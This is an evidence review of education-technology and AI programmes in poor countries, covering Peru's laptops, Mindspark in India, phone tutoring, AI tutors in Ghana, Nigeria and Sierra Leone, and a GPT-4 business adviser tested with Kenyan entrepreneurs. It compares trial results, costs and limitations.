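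Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012), in *Technology and Child Development*, studied 319 small rural schools in Peru's poorest districts. A lottery picked 209 of them, and in 2009 the government gave every pupil and teacher in those schools a laptop. Each laptop had 39 programs and about 200 books, but hardly any of the schools had internet access. About 70% of the teachers attended a 40-hour course on using the laptops in lessons.

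| After about 15 months | Schools given laptops | Comparison schools |
|---|---|---|
| Computers per pupil | 1.18 | 0.12 |
| Pupils who used a computer at school in the past week | 82% | 26% |
| Pupils who used a computer at home in the past week | 42% | 4% |

Students therefore had the laptops and used them, yet test scores in the two groups were almost identical. The estimated effect on combined mathematics and language scores is 0.003 SD, and the margin of error rules out a gain of more than 0.11 SD.

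The laptops had little effect on how children studied. Pupils attended school no more often, did no more homework and read no more, even though only 26% of comparison pupils had more than five books at home. According to the laptops' records, 45% of the programs pupils opened were standard ones (such as the word processor and the calculator), 18% were games and 14% were music programs. None of the software was closely tied to the mathematics or language curriculum, and nobody had told teachers which program to use for which lesson.

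Many pupils also left their laptops at school. The government would not replace a badly damaged or stolen laptop, so some head teachers kept the laptops locked up, and some parents feared they would have to pay for any damage. Thieves took only 0.3% of the laptops. Cristia and colleagues calculated that sending every laptop home would probably not have raised scores much, though that estimate is imprecise.

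The most encouraging result came from three tests of general mental skills, such as completing patterns and listing words. Pupils with laptops scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on average, equal to about five months of normal development, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Schooling and skills over ten years

*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) used official records to follow a separate group of 531 rural schools, which Peru had also divided by lottery, and their pupils for ten years. A 15-month trial could miss benefits that appear later, since teachers might need several years to learn how to use laptops well. The longer study found no significant effect on schools' test results, on pupils' results in secondary school, or on their chances of finishing primary or secondary school or going to university.

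A draft from the year before, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2024), gives more detail. Second-grade scores did not appear to improve as schools gained experience, and the margin of error rules out average gains above 0.05 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in reading. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year was 1 percentage point lower in the laptop schools than the 86.9% in other schools. Pupils in the laptop schools also seemed less likely to finish primary school on time, especially those whose caregivers had little schooling, but this result was not significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested. Children from poorer households accounted for most of the extra use of laptops for entertainment. This evidence is too weak to show that laptops harmed the poorest pupils, but it gives no reason to think they gained more than others.

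Pupils did learn to use the laptops. In a 2013 survey of 140 of the schools, they scored about 0.4 SD higher on tasks specific to that laptop model. Their advantage on ordinary computers was smaller and less certain, and they were no better at using the internet. The survey also found no significant effect on general mental skills overall, so the earlier gain may have been due to chance or may have faded. Teachers in the laptop schools were no more skilled with computers than other teachers, and reported using them in class for less than one extra hour a week.

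Comparison schools gradually received laptops too, and had 0.4 per pupil by 2019, so comparing the two groups could understate a late benefit. But in the first two years the comparison schools had almost no laptops, and scores in the laptop schools were still no better.

Internet access may have been more useful than laptops. Cueto and colleagues cite a quasi-experimental study in which second-grade scores at Peruvian schools were 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations higher five years after the schools went online. They suggest that the internet may offer benefits that a laptop alone does not, though differences between the schools or the research methods could also explain the different results.

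### How Mindspark finds a pupil's level

Many Indian pupils cannot follow lessons written for their grade. Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, tested pupils in government schools in Rajasthan and found that the average eighth-grader did mathematics at a fourth-grade level, with eighth-graders ranging from second-grade to eighth-grade level. India moves pupils up each year whether or not they have mastered the material, so a lesson from the eighth-grade textbook is too hard for most of the class.

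Mindspark, made by the Indian firm Educational Initiatives, is designed for this problem:

1. The pupil logs in and takes a diagnostic test, which adjusts its questions to her answers.
2. The software estimates which grade level she has actually reached in mathematics or Hindi, and starts her there. An eighth-grader who has never understood fractions might begin with fourth-grade exercises.
3. She gets feedback on her answers, and the software adjusts the exercises as she progresses.
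4. At the start of each school year, she takes a new diagnostic test, which resets her level.

The adjustment can be large. In the second year of the Rajasthan programme, more than 97% of the mathematics questions that eighth-graders saw were below eighth-grade level.

A separate trial in Rajasthan, described in J-PAL's *The Impacts of Computer-Based Individualized Instruction on Math Learning in India*, isolated the effect of matching exercises to a pupil's level among 1,528 pupils in grades six to eight. After nine months, lower-performing pupils had learned 0.22 standard deviations more mathematics if they were offered material at their own level. This suggests that weaker pupils benefit from the matching itself, not only from time at a computer.

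### The voucher lottery in Delhi

The first major trial of Mindspark took place in after-school centres in Delhi in 2015 and 2016. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (*Disrupting Education*, 2019) used a lottery to give some applicants a voucher that covered the fees. The sample was 619 pupils, about half of whom won vouchers (J-PAL, *Disrupting Education*).

After four and a half months, the winners scored 0.37 SD higher in mathematics and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi than the losers. These are intention-to-treat effects. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 90 days of attendance would raise scores by 0.6 SD in mathematics and 0.39 SD in Hindi. Together, these estimates imply that the average winner attended for about 55 days.

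Only pupils who had expressed interest entered the lottery, so they may have been keener or had more supportive parents than their classmates. A child who had to work or look after younger siblings in the afternoon was probably less likely to apply. The programme also cost about $180 per pupil a year, which is a lot in India. The state of Rajasthan, for example, spends $565 a year on each government-school pupil.

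Weak and strong pupils gained about the same number of points from the software, but the gain was proportionally larger for the weak ones because they would otherwise have learned so little. Suppose that in a year of ordinary lessons, a strong pupil gains 10 points and a weak one gains 2. If the software adds 5 points for each, the strong pupil learns one and a half times as much as before and the weak pupil three and a half times as much. The extra points help the weak pupil catch up with the curriculum, but the strong pupil still pulls ahead by 8 points a year, as before.

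The better scores came from tests that covered several grade levels. On the schools' own mathematics exams, the winners did no better on average, although pupils in the top third improved. An eighth-grader who progresses from third-grade to fifth-grade arithmetic has learned something useful, but she may still fail an eighth-grade exam. This could be a serious limitation for a poor family that needs its child to pass.

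### Adaptive software during the school day

After-school centres are expensive, so Muralidharan and Singh tested a cheaper version in 80 government schools in Rajasthan. In the 40 schools chosen by lottery, about 6,500 pupils a year used Mindspark during the school day, replacing a quarter to a half of their usual mathematics and Hindi lessons. Two pupils often shared a computer. A local assistant, paid about $150 a month, looked after the equipment and helped pupils log in but did not teach.

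| | Delhi | Rajasthan | Andhra Pradesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where pupils used the software | After-school centres | School computer labs | School tablet labs |
| Who took part | Pupils who applied | Whole classes, grades 1–8 | Whole classes, grades 6–9 |
| Length | 4.5 months | 18 months | About 17 months |
| Effect on mathematics | 0.37 SD | 0.22 SD | 0.43 SD |
| Effect on Hindi | 0.23 SD | 0.20 SD | Not taught |

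In Rajasthan, the extra learning from the programme equalled about half of what comparison pupils learned in mathematics over the same period, and two-thirds of what they learned in Hindi. These gains were smaller than Delhi's, but the programme cost about $40 per pupil a year, so it produced roughly twice as much learning per dollar as Delhi's.

Some middle schools also gave pupils more total time in the two subjects, but this probably explains little of the gain, because the effects were nearly the same in classes whose total time matched that of comparison classes. As in Delhi, scores on school exams did not improve. They did not fall either, despite the lost lessons.

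In the third year, the programme saved money by having each assistant cover three or four schools. Use initially dropped by about half, but Educational Initiatives saw this in the software's records and worked with schools until use recovered. Over the whole year, pupils spent about 15% less time on the software, and the estimated gain in mathematics fell from 0.14 to 0.10 SD, though the difference could be due to chance. Pupils seem to have learned as much per hour as before. Teachers were in the lab for only about half of the time researchers observed, so the assistants were probably important in keeping pupils at work.

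The newest large result comes from Andhra Pradesh, where the state government runs a similar programme with software from ConveGenius. Each school gets 30 tablets and is told to set aside two of its eight weekly mathematics periods for the software (Cupito 2025, *Scaling the personalized adaptive learning program in Andhra Pradesh, India*). The software tests pupils before each chapter of the state curriculum, then gives them videos and questions on what they have missed. Field staff help the schools run the labs.

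EducationWorld reports that the trial covered 14,000 pupils in 120 schools between 2023 and 2025. According to *PAL Works* (2026), a brochure that promotes adaptive learning, pupils gained 0.74 SD in mathematics in schools with the software and 0.31 SD in other schools. The difference of 0.43 SD is about twice the Rajasthan effect over a similar period.

UChicago Center in Delhi's *UChicago Study by Michael Kremer Highlights New Insights for EdTech Research* (2025) describes the gain as nearly two additional years of learning. This is misleading for readers who don't know how slowly pupils usually learn. Comparison pupils took 17 months to gain 0.31 SD, and at that pace an extra 0.43 SD would take about 24 months, so the pupils did not necessarily cover two extra years of the curriculum.

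No full paper on the trial seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so there are no published results by family income, and outside researchers cannot yet check the analysis. ConveGenius also helped organise the event where Kremer presented the findings. The trial was large and had a proper comparison group, so the software probably had a substantial effect, but the size of that effect is less certain than in Rajasthan.

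### When schools have the software but barely use it

*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports a trial of supervised use of Khan Academy, an online learning platform, in Indian schools. Organised support in schools raised use from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week. Over 31 weeks, mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation, with gains for both strong and weak pupils. In the formula used for the other technologies, the support increased sustained use without changing the software.

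Other attempts to bring learning software into ordinary lessons have failed. Muralidharan and Singh cite a large Khan Academy programme in Brazil that had no significant effect on average, and an Indian programme that lowered scores when it replaced normal teaching. In Pakistan, video lessons helped when the programme also trained and involved teachers, but did harm when it bypassed them.

A review of the wider evidence supports the contrast between Peru and India. Singh, Navarro-Sola and Oreopoulos (2025), in *Education Technology*, conclude that software that personalises practice produces the most consistent gains, and that results depend more on how schools use a tool than on which one they buy. IIES's summary of the review, *EdTech boosts learning only when paired with strong pedagogy* (2025), reports that handing out devices without changing teaching rarely improves learning and sometimes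 makes it worse.

Two of the review's three authors ran trials described here, so the review is not fully independent. But *EdTech in Developing Countries* (Rodriguez-Segura, 2022) had already reached a similar conclusion from studies across developing countries. It found that access to technology is not enough to improve learning, although some of the more effective programmes cannot work without technology.

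Singh and colleagues propose a cheap check that a school system can make before running a year-long trial. Within a few weeks, it can see whether pupils reliably practise for at least 30 minutes a week on exercises of the right difficulty. If they don't, their test scores are unlikely to rise. The same check would suit AI tutors based on large language models, which the review treats as an extension of adaptive software. Such tutors can explain more, but can also give wrong explanations or do too much of the pupil's thinking.

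### Gaps between richer and poorer pupils

In Rajasthan, Muralidharan and Singh found no difference in gains by family background, sex or starting score. This is a better result for poor pupils than many technologies achieve, but it left the gap between richer and poorer classmates about the same. Since most disadvantaged children attend government schools, the software could still narrow the gap between them and private-school pupils if private schools didn't adopt similar software. Neither trial measured this effect.

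The comparison by family background covers only pupils in schools that could run a computer lab. The 80 schools were larger and better equipped than the state's stand-alone primary schools, and Educational Initiatives had picked them because they had suitable facilities. The results don't show how the software would work in a one-room village school, or how much it would help a child who is often absent. If governments install it only where labs already exist, pupils in the poorest schools could fall further behind.

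Cost gives governments a reason to start with schools that already have computers. In its third year, the Rajasthan programme cost about $25 per pupil including computers, but $11 without them. By 2024–25, Mindspark was running in 2,217 government schools in 13 Indian states, with about 266,000 pupils. Rajasthan alone had around 10,000 better-equipped schools, so the software could expand to many more schools before it reaches the poorest ones.

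It is also unclear how long the gains last. After 30 months, pupils in Rajasthan were ahead by 0.24 SD in mathematics and 0.21 SD in Hindi, barely more than after 18 months, because some of each year's gain had faded. Muralidharan and Singh had planned to follow the pupils for longer, but schools closed for about 18 months during the COVID-19 pandemic. Peru's laptops produced disappointing results over ten years, but no comparable study shows whether Mindspark's pupils stayed in school longer or earned more as adults.

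## Tutoring by phone call and by chatbot

Software like Mindspark needs a computer lab, which the poorest schools don't have. Teachers can tutor children over an ordinary phone, and researchers tested this in six countries while schools were closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Children who received weekly calls learned more in all six. AI tutors have since produced similar gains in Ghana, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, but all three programmes ran in timetabled school sessions, with a device provided or shared.

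### Weekly calls during school closures

The first trial took place in Botswana, where the charity Youth Impact texted arithmetic problems to parents and phoned some of them to work through the problems with their child. J-PAL's *Limiting Learning Loss using Phone-based Programming during Covid-19 in Botswana* reports that the trial covered 4,500 households. *Experimental evidence on learning using low-tech when school is out* (Angrist, Bergman and Matsheng, 2022) found that texts and calls together raised scores by 0.12 standard deviations.

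Youth Impact then helped partners in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda to repeat the programme. Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues (2023), in *Building Resilient Education Systems*, describe how it worked:

1. The tutor arranges a time with a parent, who hands the child the phone or puts it on loudspeaker.
2. For about 20 minutes, the tutor and child solve problems at the child's own level. A child who can add but not subtract practises subtraction.
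3. The call ends with one test question. If the child answers correctly, the next call moves on to a harder operation.

A child who took every call over the eight weeks received less than three hours of tutoring. The trials enrolled 16,936 households, mostly with children in grades 3 to 5. At the start, 36% of the children could not do any of the four basic operations and only 7% could divide. A few months after the calls ended, interviewers tested a random sample of the children by phone.

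| | Texts only | Texts and calls | Schools during the trial | Who made the calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Not tested | 0.21 SD | Partly closed | Teachers from the child's school |
| Kenya | −0.02 SD* | 0.09 SD | Reopened partway through | The child's class teacher |
| Nepal | 0.05 SD* | 0.14 SD | Opened and closed repeatedly | Government teachers or charity staff |
| Philippines | 0.09 SD* | 0.45 SD | Closed throughout | Government teachers or hired tutors |
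| Uganda | 0.21 SD | 0.89 SD | Closed for nearly two years | Community volunteers |

Asterisks mark estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level. Across all five countries, the average gain was 0.33 SD with calls and 0.08 SD with texts alone.

Gains varied widely between countries. In Uganda, 48% of fourth-graders who received calls could divide by the end, compared with 10% of those who received nothing. Gains were much smaller in the three countries where schools were open at least part of the time. Angrist and colleagues offer two explanations. Children in Uganda and the Philippines had the least access to other schooling, and tutors there were better at matching lessons to the child's level. About 51% of lessons matched the child's level in Nepal, compared with 82% in Uganda. The data cannot show how much each factor mattered, so a government that runs the programme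 when schools are open should probably expect gains closer to Nepal's than Uganda's.

Matching lessons to each child's level seems to matter. Angrist and colleagues cite a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers phoned pupils to go over radio lessons without adjusting them to each child. These pupils learned no more than others.

In Nepal and the Philippines, a lottery decided whether a government teacher or a charity worker made the calls. Children gained 0.31 SD with government teachers and 0.26 SD with charity workers, a difference that could be due to chance. This is encouraging because programmes often stop working when governments take them over.

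The programme cost about $11 per child. A full-time tutor had about 20 pupils, so this comes to about $220 per tutor for eight weeks, including airtime. The $11 may therefore not include the full salaries of teachers the government already employed.

The test covered only the four operations that the tutors taught. But the share of children who could solve a fraction problem also rose, from 21% to 27%, although the calls did not cover fractions. Testing by phone does not seem to have distorted the results, since Kenyan pupils scored about the same when interviewers retested them in person.

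### Which families the calls reached

Over 95% of the families assigned to calls answered at least one, and 70–80% took part in a typical week. Fewer than 5% of families in the Nepali and Philippine samples had used radio lessons.

Many of the pupils were probably poor. The Indian sample came mostly from rural families in the most marginalised castes, and the Ugandan trial took place in some of the country's most rural districts. But the Kenyan pupils attended low-cost private schools. None of the trials reports consumption. All needed a phone number for each child, usually a parent's.

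Angrist and colleagues report that children gained most if the adult helping them had only a primary education. In their detailed results, the gain was about 0.42 SD for children whose caregivers had finished only primary school and 0.33 SD for those whose caregivers had gone further, but 0.21 SD for the rest, whose caregivers had apparently not finished primary school. These differences are too uncertain to establish who gained most, but they suggest that the benefit of a call may depend partly on help from an adult at home.

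### Rori in Ghana

Rori is a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, built by Rising Academies, a network of schools. Most of the teaching is a fixed curriculum of more than 500 short lessons that follow an international list of mathematics skills. Pupils send their answers as messages. Rori also uses language models, for instance for conversations about a pupil's goals in mathematics.

*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024) compares two groups of pupils in grades 3 to 9 at Rising Academies' schools in Ghana. One group used Rori for two 30-minute sessions a week during study hall, while the other had study hall as usual. Over eight months, the Rori group's scores rose by 0.37 SD more than the other group's.

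This is a large gain for an hour a week, but the pupils who used Rori spent an extra hour a week on mathematics. Some might have learned nearly as much from a workbook, which the study did not test. The study also tested Rori only where the school set aside time and pupils had a phone in front of them. A child who has to borrow her father's phone in the evening may use Rori much less.

### Copilot after school in Edo State

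*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested a general-purpose chatbot in Edo State, southern Nigeria. Pupils in their first year of senior secondary school used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, to practise English after school for six weeks. Teachers stayed in the room. According to ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, they guided the pupils, suggested further prompts and ended each session with a short discussion of what the pupils had learned.

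A lottery decided who could join, and the winners scored 0.31 SD higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. This figure somewhat overstates the programme's benefit, because the programme taught pupils to use AI and the comparison pupils had no such lessons. The gain in English alone was 0.23 SD.

The pupils also scored 0.21 SD higher on their ordinary school exam, according to a review of 14 experiments, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Mindspark's pupils made no such progress on their school exams. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the code for *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* for the World Bank and reproduced every result.

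Pupils at all levels benefited, but girls and pupils with better earlier results gained the most. As with Rori, the gain includes the effect of extra practice, here with a teacher present. The trial had no group that spent the same afternoons with a teacher but no chatbot, so it is unclear how much Copilot itself contributed.

### Gemini in mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone

A trial in Sierra Leone in late 2025 avoided this problem by replacing some ordinary lessons with chatbot sessions instead of adding extra ones. In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI report on 1,763 pupils in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools. They randomly chose half of the 48 classes to use Google's Gemini chatbot in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Pupils used its Guided Learning mode, which mostly asks questions that lead them towards an answer.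 Only 2% of the chatbot's messages gave a solution outright.

Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher on a test taken without AI. The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, because the trial assigned whole classes at random and included only 48. Google helped run the trial and analysed the results, but an outside company wrote and marked the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

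Stronger pupils gained far more than weaker ones. The trial's estimates imply the following gains:

| Pupil's mathematics score at the start | Gain from Gemini |
|---|---|
| 1 SD above average | about 0.45 SD |
| Average | 0.25 SD |
| 1 SD below average | about 0.06 SD |

The gain was also confined to the older pupils. Eighth-grade classes improved by about 0.35 SD, while seventh-grade classes with Gemini did slightly worse than those without it. Only 16 classes were in seventh grade, so the apparent loss may be due to chance, though younger pupils may have found it harder to learn from a chatbot.

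Adaptive software in Rajasthan helped weak and strong pupils about equally, probably because it started each one at the right level. In Sierra Leone, the teacher set one topic for the whole class, and pupils needed to know enough about it to ask useful questions. The LearnLM team suspects that a lack of motivation, reading skills and digital skills held weaker pupils back, and does not expect more capable models alone to solve this. But pupils with low English reading scores did not gain measurably less than others, so reading may not have been the main obstacle.

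### Learning that remains without AI

A chatbot can help pupils get the right answers without helping them learn. In the best-known example, Bastani and colleagues gave secondary school pupils in Turkey GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), pupils with unrestricted access did 48% better than others during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without AI.

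The loss on the exam was 0.19 SD. A second group used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers. These pupils scored about the same on the exam as those without AI, so the hints prevented the harm but did not produce a lasting benefit.

Contractor and Reyes therefore counted only experiments in which students took the test without AI. Across the 14 studies, students who had learned with AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on average than those who had not, with a range from 0.08 to 0.29. This average combines very different tools and students. Only the Nigerian and Sierra Leonean studies took place in Africa, and many of the others tested university students, who can usually read well and study alone.

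Studies of a single subject are less encouraging. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pools ten studies of people learning to program and finds a gain of 0.14 SD, which could be due to chance. Some of those studies let students use AI during the test, which can overstate how much they learned. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated review of mathematics studies, concludes that AI may help most alongside regular teaching, or when a teacher or tutor leads the work.

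Contractor and Reyes's own experiment suggests that AI's effect on learning depends on how students use it. They asked 211 American undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed a random half to use AI. A week later, those allowed AI scored 0.21 SD higher on a test taken without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students who had let AI write for them initially produced essays 1.5 SD better than the comparison group's, but they had no advantage when they wrote another essay without AI a week later. Students chose how to use AI, so the comparison does not prove that letting it write caused them to learn less.

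Experiments that randomly assign how students use AI provide stronger evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered some students towards explanations or hints. In four of them, these students later scored higher than students who used the same AI freely. For a school, stopping the AI from giving answers may therefore matter as much as which model it chooses.

### Converting test scores into years of schooling

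Reports on these programmes often convert gains in standard deviations (SD) into years of schooling, which are easier to picture. According to the World Bank's AI report, for example, Rori produces nearly a year of mathematics learning for $5 per pupil. Converting Rori's gain of 0.37 SD into years requires an assumption about how much a pupil learns in a year, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

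Angrist and colleagues measure the gains from phone tutoring in years of high-quality schooling, meaning what pupils would learn in a good school system. They calculate that the tutoring yields 3.9 such years per $100, or 0.43 of a year for the $11 spent on each child. The calls raised scores by 0.33 SD, so a full year equals about 0.77 SD. At that rate, Rori's gain of 0.37 SD is about half a year.

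The LearnLM team instead uses typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, where many pupils learn little. It equates 0.258 SD with 1.2 to 1.7 years of progress, so one year equals only 0.15 to 0.21 SD.

| What counts as a year | Learning in a year | Rori's 0.37 SD in years |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality schooling | 0.77 SD | 0.5 |
| Rate implied by "nearly a year" | about 0.4 SD | nearly 1 |
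| Typical schooling in poorer countries | 0.15–0.21 SD | 1.7–2.4 |

The same test result can therefore represent anything from half a year to more than two years of learning. As in Andhra Pradesh, a gain expressed in years looks larger in places where pupils normally learn little. In Sierra Leone, the comparison pupils' scores rose by only 0.007 SD during the nine-week trial. At that pace, they would need more than six years to gain 0.258 SD, but it would be wrong to conclude that pupils using Gemini learned six years of mathematics in one term.

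Converting gains into years of schooling can also suggest that pupils covered everything a year of school teaches. Phone tutoring would be worth 1.5 to 2.2 years at the rate for typical schooling, although the children had spent less than three hours on four arithmetic operations. The same problem arises with the Edo State programme, which De Simone and colleagues equate with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. Their estimate matches the 0.31 SD gain on the test that included digital skills and AI. The gain in English alone would be worth only 1.1 to 1.5 years, and the programme did not take pupils through a year of science or history.

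The $5 in the World Bank's claim probably leaves out the cost of the adult who supervises study hall, because the schools already paid for one. Rori would cost more in a school without study hall or phones.

### What the AI tutors needed from people

| | Phone calls | Rori | Copilot in Edo State | Gemini in Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | A tutor on every call | School staff running study hall | Teachers guiding each session | Teachers planning and leading lessons, and a monitor in each school |
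| Device | Any phone in the family | One that runs WhatsApp | One that runs Copilot | A tablet or computer for every two pupils |
| Time | 20 minutes a week for 8 weeks | An hour a week for 8 months | After school for 6 weeks | 90 minutes a week for 8 weeks |
| Ordinary lessons | Usually closed or disrupted | Continued in full | Continued in full | Half replaced in mathematics |
| Gain | 0.33 SD in arithmetic | 0.37 SD in mathematics | 0.23 SD in English | 0.26 SD in mathematics |

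The gains in the bottom row come from different tests, so comparing them is not a reliable way to rank the programmes. None of the trials compared a chatbot with a tutor on the phone.

In Sierra Leone, teachers had five to six hours of training, wrote the opening prompts for each lesson and led a discussion afterwards. The monitors charged the tablets and fixed technical problems. All this work by adults explains much of the high use. 69% of pupils spent at least 12 hours in lessons with Gemini, whereas the LearnLM team notes that voluntary use of new educational tools is often around 5%.

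People may also need to check what the AI writes. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM team and Eedi, which runs a mathematics platform, tested an AI tutor with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. Human tutors read every message before it went out and approved 76% with almost no changes. Pupils who used the supervised AI did at least as well as those who chatted with a human tutor. Because the tutors could rewrite the other messages, the trial did not test how well the AI would teach alone. Newer models probably need fewer corrections, but a school with too few teachers could not provide this supervision.

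The Nigerian and Sierra Leonean programmes also helped only children who had reached secondary school. In Sierra Leone, fewer than two-thirds of pupils complete junior secondary school, and those who leave early are probably poorer than those who stay. The phone calls served younger children and needed neither a classroom nor the internet. They also worked in local languages, including more than 12 in Nepal. An AI tutor that spoke those languages over an ordinary phone line could in principle reach the same families without a teacher on every call. But it would have to keep a seven-year-old's attention and detect when the child was guessing.

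## AI advice for small businesses in Kenya and cash recipients in Rwanda

Adults who ask a chatbot for business advice usually have to judge the answers on their own, whereas the pupils who used Gemini in Sierra Leone had a teacher to set the topic and discuss the answers. In a randomized trial in Kenya, an AI adviser did not measurably raise small businesses' earnings on average, and it seems to have reduced earnings at businesses that were already doing badly. In rural Rwanda, the charity GiveDirectly offered a chatbot to people who were receiving about $1,000 in cash, but the charity has so far measured only how recipients used the chatbot.

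### A business adviser on WhatsApp

Otis, Clarke and colleagues describe the Kenyan trial in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*. In 2023, they recruited 640 business owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. About a quarter sold food, a fifth sold clothes and a fifth worked in farming. A lottery gave 322 of them access to a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. The other 318 got links to free business guides, which hardly any seem to have used.

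The researchers instructed GPT-4 to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions that an owner with little money could carry out. Owners could then type a number to learn more about a suggestion. They also got a short introduction, with a tip to describe their business in detail and a warning that some of the advice might be wrong. Almost nine in ten owners asked the adviser at least one question.

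The researchers surveyed the owners three times before the adviser was available and four times in about two months afterwards. They combined each owner's weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index, and compared owners who had started in the top half of the sample on that index with those who had started in the bottom half. They had planned this comparison before the follow-up surveys.

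| Owners | Effect of AI on the index (95% range) | Approximate change in revenue and profit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 SD (−0.06 to 0.16) | No clear change |
| Bottom half at the start | −0.09 SD (−0.15 to −0.03) | Nearly 10% lower |
| Top half at the start | 0.19 SD (−0.02 to 0.38) | Over 15% higher |

The middle column comes from a draft, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), and the final estimates differ slightly. The loss in the bottom half is smaller than the gain in the top half but more certain, because earnings vary much less among smaller businesses. Adjusted for the number of comparisons, the p-value is 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. The size of the loss is still uncertain. If 0.09 SD is nearly 10%, the range is about 3% to 16%.

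### Which suggestions owners followed

Several earlier studies had found that AI helped the weakest workers most, so Otis and colleagues searched the owners' chats and survey answers for the reason their result was different. Owners in the two halves asked about similar topics and got similar advice. The researchers concluded that the halves' results differed because of which suggestions owners chose and how they carried them out.

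In one of two long conversations in the appendix, a milk seller from the bottom half was losing customers after he raised his prices because his supplier had. The adviser suggested explaining the increase, selling smaller quantities and rewarding bulk buyers, for instance by giving them a free litre for every ten. That offer would cut his price to them by 9% just after his costs had gone up, though the chat doesn't show whether he made the offer. He then asked what else he could sell. The adviser's ideas included other dairy products, but he could not find a reliable supplier and his yoghurt failed. Its next suggestions included cheese, desserts and training workshops.

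An owner from the top half, who ran a fast-food stall near a minibus terminus, questioned the advice more. When the adviser suggested unusual dishes, the owner replied that these would raise prices and scare off customers with low or middle incomes. The adviser then suggested cheaper options, such as smaller portions. The owner tried a new special meal, reported fair returns, and asked whether to replace the whole menu. The adviser recommended adding one dish at a time. The appendix does not report either owner's profits, so these conversations illustrate the explanation but do not test it.

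The researchers also counted what owners wrote when asked how they had changed their businesses.

| | Bottom half | Top half |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the adviser (median user) | 9 | 8 |
| Suggestions received (median user) | 15 | 15 |
| Owners without AI who mentioned discounts or advertising | 41% | 55% |
| Effect of AI on mentioning discounts or advertising | +12 percentage points | −5 points (not significant) |
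| Effect of AI on mentioning the AI adviser | +2 points (not significant) | +10 points |

AI led more owners in the bottom half to offer discounts or advertise, which lowers profit unless it brings in enough extra sales. Owners in the top half more often described changes specific to their business. One rented out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a way to keep working during power cuts.

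This explanation is plausible but much less certain than the gap in earnings, because the trial did not randomly assign owners to follow particular suggestions and the researchers looked for the explanation after seeing the results. Top-half owners without AI mentioned discounts or advertising about as often as bottom-half owners with it, so these tactics are not always harmful. They may suit a shop with healthy profit margins but hurt one that barely covers its costs. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues had concluded that low performers did worse because they asked for help with harder tasks, but they later dropped this explanation. Answers to their planned survey questions on matters such as bookkeeping and time management showed no consistent pattern.

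### How reliable the earnings figures are

Owners reported their own sales and profits, and few small shops keep exact accounts. Ordinary mistakes are unlikely to explain the result, because the lottery should have left both groups equally prone to them. The adviser might have taught owners to count costs they used to overlook, which would lower their reported profit without making them poorer. This is probably not the main reason for the result, because revenue showed the same pattern and does not depend on costs.

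The result depends partly on how the researchers measured performance. Their plan listed four versions of the index, two in shillings and two on a scale similar to a logarithm, which gives more weight to percentage changes. The results were weakest on the logarithmic scale. Otis and colleagues rely on the versions in shillings because the logarithmic ones are very sensitive to businesses that report no income. That is a good reason, but the finding would be more convincing if it held equally well in all four versions.

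Two months is also a short time to judge a business decision. A new product may lose money before it attracts customers, and an early gain may fade. *Short Messages Fall Short for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Mehmood 2024) describes a randomized trial that used an older technology, text messages, to offer business training to 4,700 owners of very small businesses in Kenya. Three months later, business practices and results had improved, especially among younger owners. But owners had stopped using the lessons within five months, and all the gains had disappeared after a year. If Otis and colleagues had followed the owners in their study for a year, both the losses and the gains might have faded too.

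Some of the gains may have come from taking customers from neighbouring shops, as with the new traders in the M-PESA study. Owners in the top half are unlikely to have taken customers from those in the bottom half, because the owners were scattered across Kenya.

### Newer models and other designs

The milk seller might have learned from a newer model that a bulk discount would wipe out his profit. But the quality of its advice would still have depended on the information users gave it, as it did with the AI that advised health workers in Kano, and the average question in the Kenyan trial was only about 14 words long.

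The design of an AI adviser may matter as much as the model it uses. In *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised*, Klinger (2024) compares the Kenyan mentor to a brainstorming engine, which suits owners who can pick out the good ideas. Klinger, who is developing a different AI coach, also mentions that a later trial by Nicholas Otis tested another design and had quite different results, but gives no figures. Educate!, an organisation that supports young entrepreneurs, is building a coach that uses the owner's daily records of sales and expenses to work out profit, point out missing costs and suggest what to do next. Human advisers handle the harder problems. This approach should make it easier to spot a discount that loses money, though owners have to enter their records every day.

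David Holtz, one of the trial's researchers, told Columbia Business School that the Kenyan adviser was "just a few tweaks away" from probably helping the great majority of people. No published trial yet supports this. The adviser's low cost is a reason to keep trying. Holtz puts it at a few dollars per person after development, while most business training costs hundreds. The gain in the top half, if real, is about as large as the gains from good human mentoring.

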